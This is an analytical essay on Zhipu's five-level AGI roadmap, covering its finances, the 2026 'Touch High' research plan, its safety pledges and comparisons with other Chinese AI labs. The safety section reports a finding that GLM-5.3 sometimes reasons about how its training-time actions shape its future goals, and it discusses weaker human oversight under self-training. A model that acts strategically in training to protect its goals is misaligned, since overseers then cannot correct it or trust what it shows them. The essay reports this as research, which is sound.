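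A defender of the roadmap could reply that L5 means more than solving problems people have already posed. Zhang Fan spoke of investigating the laws of science, and a scientist who does that has to decide which questions are worth asking. 字母榜 describes a test of this kind, in which an AI has all the information available in Einstein's time and must work out general relativity for itself. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the AI of the day clearly could not do this. He said so before the October proof, but proving an existing conjecture wouldn't show that an AI could pass this test.

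This reply has some merit, but it understates what the AI contributed. Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist on the Unique Games Conjecture, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Although people supplied the question, the AI came up with an idea they had not found. The reply also makes L5 harder to test, because judges would have to agree on how original a question was.

A better defence is that the order may hold within each subject. Software can check work in mathematics, so a model can practise with little human marking and may reach L4 and then L5 there while still depending on people in other subjects. This defence keeps the order but replaces the single ladder with a separate one for each subject.

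Reuters reported in September 2025 that Zhang Peng expected AI in 2030 to be ahead of people in some respects and far behind in many. The first part of his forecast has already come true, at least for parts of mathematics. If the second part is also right, a model's level depends on the task.

GLM-5.3 performs unevenly even within cybersecurity. In Zhipu's tests, it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming software flaws, slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests attacking hardened software, it scored 54.4 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5.

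### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check a good deal at the first three levels. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks of safety testing, but they can now be downloaded from the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the published tests or invent new ones. This matters because some of the launch claims, including a 50 percent improvement over GLM-5.2 in an internal coding evaluation, rest on Zhipu's own benchmarks. Outsiders still can't determine whether the model has passed a level, because Zhipu hasn't said what score would count.

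L4 is harder to check. Testers can use a model's weights to see what it can do, but not to find out who labelled its training data, and Zhipu hasn't disclosed the data specific to GLM-5.3. In the GLM-5.3-Flash case, a programmer can read the rounding fix in the public code library, but only Zhipu can show how much of it the agent wrote or measure the throughput of its cluster.

PostTrainBench comes fairly close to testing for L4. An agent trains four other language models, and its score depends on how well they do on seven benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 34.3 percent, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 34.1. But a system could be good at improving other models without ever improving itself. To confirm L4, an auditor would need access to a training run, with a record of every label and correction that people supplied. An L5 result in mathematics would be much easier to confirm, because anyone can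 run a computer-checked proof through the checker. Outsiders may well be able to confirm such a result before they can confirm that any model has passed L4.

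## What does the roadmap show about the strategy of Zhipu and other Chinese laboratories?

Zhipu's main decisions since 2024 are roughly consistent with the five levels, but there is little evidence that the levels caused them. If the levels had caused them, the list should have come before the decisions and named what Zhipu later spent money on.

Zhipu launched its agent AutoGLM about six weeks before Zhang Fan's talk, so he already had a product to place at L3. Tang's ten-year plan, from about 2023, had called for AI to use tools within three years. Zhipu's work on agents therefore followed an earlier plan, and the five-level list seems to be more a description of work already under way.

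Zhipu's bet on coding is harder to trace to the levels. The company began moving resources into coding in early 2025, though coding has no level of its own. Tang later attributed the choice to R1, the open reasoning model that Zhipu's Chinese rival DeepSeek released that January. In his view R1 had more or less finished the exploration of chat, so Zhipu bet on coding and reasoning, which agents also need. This choice fits the levels, since reasoning is L2 and self-learning is easiest to check in code, but a bet on robots or phone assistants would have fit them about as well.

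By August 2026 Zhipu was using its newer ladder, from chat to autonomous AI. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), it insists that a company can only climb the steps in order, and names a hurdle before each one:

- For coding, someone must be able to check the result.
- For agents, the model must plan long tasks and recover from its errors.
- For co-work, a professional must be willing to review the output instead of redoing it.
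- For autonomous AI, the model must be able to judge whether its own output is correct.

The last hurdle is Zhang Fan's labelling problem in a commercial setting. Zhipu doesn't quantify any of the hurdles, but it gives its own rough estimates of market size for several of the steps, from about $100 billion for chat to $5 trillion for co-work. It tells investors not to rely on these estimates.

Coding got its own step in the roadmap only after it had become Zhipu's main source of revenue. Agents now come after coding, although Zhipu launched its phone agent before it committed to coding. One could defend this order by arguing that the roadmap ranks dependable abilities and that the 2024 agent wasn't dependable. That seems fair, but it also suggests that Zhipu worked out the order in hindsight.

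### The listing and the cost of research

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. Wang (2026), in *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut*, reports that the company planned to spend 70 percent of the proceeds on research into general-purpose models, including pre-trained models, reasoning models and agents. The rest was for its cloud platform, partner network and strategic investments. The research categories resemble the lower levels of the roadmap, but they are also the products Zhipu was selling.

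On the same day, Tang told staff to return fully to research on foundation models, the general models on which Zhipu builds its products. He also announced X-Lab, a unit for new model architectures, new "cognitive paradigms" and new software or hardware projects. TechNode describes the unit as aligned with Zhipu's long-term AGI roadmap, which is the closest thing to a documented link between a roadmap and a decision. Its report gives no budget or target level for X-Lab.

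The accounts show what the research costs. Amounts in the table are in millions of yuan. The 2025 figures come from Longport, an investor site, and the 2026 figures come from the interim announcement.

| Period | Revenue | Research and development | Net loss | Research spending per yuan of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 57 | 84 | 144 | 1.5 |
| 2023 | 125 | 529 | 788 | 4.2 |
| 2024 | 312 | 2,195 | 2,958 | 7.0 |
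| 2025 | 724 | 3,180 | 4,718 | 4.4 |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | 2,131 | 2,072 | 2.2 |

Over these four and a half years Zhipu spent about 8.1 billion yuan on research and took in about 2.2 billion in revenue. Its net loss shrank in 2026 largely because an accounting charge on investors' shares mostly disappeared with the listing. Excluding that charge and a few similar items, the loss grew by 12 percent from the first half of 2025.

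Coding changed the source of Zhipu's revenue. In the first half of 2025, 85 percent came from installing models on customers' own computers. A year later, 86.5 percent came from the cloud, where customers mostly pay for what they use. In October 2025, DoNews carried reports that Zhipu was cutting staff before the listing, partly to move away from inefficient custom projects. Zhipu was also able to charge more. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports a 30 percent price rise in February 2026 and more than 242,000 paying developers. In China Daily (2026), J.P. Morgan analyst Olivia Xu took rising prices as a sign that customers were paying for quality.

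In the first half of 2026, Zhipu's gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service) was 252 million yuan, which still covered only 12 percent of its research spending. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) ("Revenue up fourfold, two billion lost: Zhipu has yet to prove itself") calculates that the increase in Zhipu's gross profit over the year covered less than 30 percent of the increase in its research spending.

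That may be changing quickly. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) ("Zhipu's first-half revenue up 400%, August ARR at $1.6 billion") gives annualised revenue of $1.6 billion for August. Huxiu calculates that this is about 900 million yuan in a single month, nearly as much as in the whole first half. If the cloud business kept its first-half margin of 24.6 percent, a month like that would cover roughly 60 percent of research spending at the first-half rate. Stockopedia's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* reports that analysts expected an adjusted profit by 2028. But research spending will probably rise, given what Zhipu announced in July.

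### The Touch High plan

On 11 July 2026 Tang sent staff a letter announcing the "Touch High" plan, two years of investment aimed at AGI. Jiang (2026), in *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, quotes his promise not to pursue "short-term monetisation from AI applications". The letter doesn't mention L1 to L5. Tang writes instead of three mountains to climb (long tasks, autonomous agents and self-evolution), then sets out four priorities, which match the levels only in part:

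- Long tasks: a model should plan and carry out work that lasts weeks, months or even years, with a new form of memory that lets it learn on the job. Tang's example is designing a cancer drug, which the model would split into thousands of smaller tasks. This is mostly L3, though learning on the job belongs to L4.
- Autonomous agent systems: thousands of agents with different skills should debate, share out work and review each other's code around the clock. Each agent would be at L3, but no level covers the organisation they form.
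- Full self-training: to the self-made training data planned for GLM-6.0, Tang adds competition between models and a secure sandbox in which a system could rewrite its own code. This is L4 and goes further, since Zhang Fan spoke only of doing without human labels.
- Safety governance: this matches no level.

L5 has no research priority of its own, but it appears in Tang's definition of AGI. He defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, able to produce original knowledge on the level of relativity. In 2024, discovering the laws of science seemed to lie beyond AGI. Now it is Tang's only test of whether Zhipu has reached AGI, and it is far harder than the common test of average human ability. Tang also expects AI to go on to develop a sense of self, emotions and consciousness. Consciousness was already in his plan of about 2023.

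The priority on groups of agents seems to have come partly from outside the company. Tang cites Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* for the idea that superintelligence could emerge from a large enough number of AGI systems, even if no single model ever exceeds human ability. If the number of running systems grew tenfold each year, there could be 100 million of them after five years, all sharing what they learn. Anyone convinced by this argument has a reason, not found in the order of the levels, to build agent societies before self-learning is finished.

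Zhipu's finances may explain the letter's timing better than the roadmap's levels do. At the end of June Zhipu had about 4 billion yuan in cash, enough for roughly a year of losses at the first-half rate but too little for a two-year research push. On 13 July, two days after the letter, it completed a sale of new shares that raised about 27 billion yuan before costs, more than eight times its research spending in 2025. Companies usually agree the price of such a sale some days before completing it, so the letter probably didn't affect the price, but the new shareholders could learn from it what their money was for.

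Zhipu kept selling its products in the meantime. In August it opened its coding subscription to all users and released GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2. The letter is best read as a promise about where new research money will go rather than a description of the whole business.

Tang also presents Zhipu's past as a series of "counterintuitive" choices that turned out well, but his account is not entirely reliable. He says GLM-130B came a year and a half before ChatGPT took off, but Zhipu and Tsinghua released it in August 2022, less than four months before ChatGPT's release.

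### Safety and self-training

The 2024 version has no known safety condition for any level. Zhang Fan raised the problem of supervising superhuman AI while explaining L4, but he didn't say that Zhipu would have to solve it before going further.

The 2026 plan is much more explicit about safety. Tang calls it the priority he most wants to stress, and says that work on superintelligence and on superalignment must advance together. He promises resources on the order of ten billion, presumably yuan, for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to learn how it reaches its decisions. That would be about three times what Zhipu spent on all its research in 2025. He also wants to write ethics, social norms and Chinese law into the model's values as basic axioms, rather than add safety patches afterwards. This is an aspiration for now, because developers currently shape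 a model's values through training examples and feedback, which don't guarantee that it will follow a rule in a new situation.

The interpretability promise has no deadline, and the governance passage in the *Interim Results Announcement* seven weeks later doesn't mention it. Zhipu instead promises there that people will keep the final judgement of capabilities and risks, however much of the training is done by models, and that outside institutions will carry out independent evaluations. Zhipu says it already works this way in cybersecurity, where outside teams test models before release and only verified researchers get the most sensitive capabilities.

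This is a sensible division of labour, but self-training would weaken it by giving people fewer chances to catch errors. Tang wants self-training to stop the physical limits of human engineers from restricting the speed of progress. Neither the letter nor the governance passage names a result that would make Zhipu slow down or stop.

Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, October 2026). The model apparently does this to protect goals it believes its developers want, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. This would matter more under full self-training, because a model that writes its successor's data and tests has many more ways to act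 on such reasoning. Interpretability could help if it let engineers detect the reasoning when the model didn't write it down.

Open release complicates the safety commitments too. Popa (2026) reports in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that Tang believes security comes from broad participation and oversight, and that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's best open models. Outsiders can examine an open model, as Apollo's work shows, but anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Controlled access therefore protects mainly what Zhipu keeps on its own servers. Open release also has a commercial purpose, since Zhipu says wide distribution brings in feedback from real tasks.

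### Other Chinese companies

Self-learning is a common goal among Chinese laboratories. On 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu's listing, Tang spoke at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing alongside Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team and Yao Shunyu of Tencent. Yao said that autonomous learning was already happening, since Anthropic's Claude was writing most of the code for its own programming tool, and that the change would look gradual. Lin was more worried about the actions a self-directed model might take than about what it might say.

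The speakers were cautious about their prospects. Tang said the gap with American laboratories might be widening. Lin put the chance of a Chinese company taking the lead within three to five years at no more than 20 percent. He explained that serving customers used most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote far more to research.

In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a three-stage path to superintelligence that is close to Zhipu's. AI first learns from people, then uses tools to assist them autonomously, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. The second stage covers roughly L3, and the third combines L4 and L5. Wu called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the goal. He presented the path at Alibaba's cloud conference, where it also gave customers a reason to rent the company's computing power. He also said Alibaba would add to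 its plan to invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

DeepSeek has published no widely known roadmap of this kind. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 暗涌 (Waves) in July 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. He named three bets: mathematics and code, multimodal ability, and language itself. He said that mathematics and code, like Go, are closed systems with checkable answers, where a model might reach high intelligence through self-learning. Two years later, Zhipu gave much the same reason for concentrating on code, so the idea is not unique to its roadmap.

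Jiang reports that Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, another listed rival, promised in July 2026 to take no salary until the company achieved AGI. MiniMax was trying to raise about $2 billion at the time. As with Tang's letter, the commitment to AGI came just as the company needed money from investors.

### Superintelligence or applications first?

In *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University assessed Chinese scientific papers and concluded that China's public claim to be working toward AGI was genuine. Papers are better evidence of this than speeches, because researchers have to do some of the work before writing them. But papers don't show how much a company is willing to spend, and the assessment predates most of the decisions described here.

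Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the analyst Selina Xu argued the opposite in the New York Times in August 2025. They wrote that American companies are fixated on AGI while China concentrates on putting existing AI to use. The "AI Plus" plan, which China's State Council published that same month, supports their view. It aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027.

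The two readings partly describe different actors. A government can want AI in factories and hospitals while the founders of the country's AI companies want superintelligence, and those companies can earn money from applications while working on superintelligence. Lin's remark about computing power also suggests that limited resources explain some of the emphasis on applications, so a laboratory that uses most of its chips to serve customers may not have chosen that balance freely.

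Zhipu's accounts fit the first reading better. In the first half of 2026 it raised research spending by 34 percent and cut sales and marketing by 15 percent, which would be strange for a company that put near-term revenue first. It is less clear that Zhipu is aiming its research at superintelligence, because the long-task training that might lead there also produces a better coding product. The accounts can't show which goal Zhipu is pursuing until the two require different spending.

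Zhipu is also an unusual company to generalise from. It came out of a university laboratory and depends on outside investors, whereas Alibaba and Tencent can pay for research from their other businesses and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. A roadmap takes little effort to publish, and Zhipu has replaced its own at least once, so how it spends the money it raised in July will be more informative. Over the next two years, its reports to shareholders should show how much went into research and how much into serving customers, and perhaps whether interpretability received close to ten billion.
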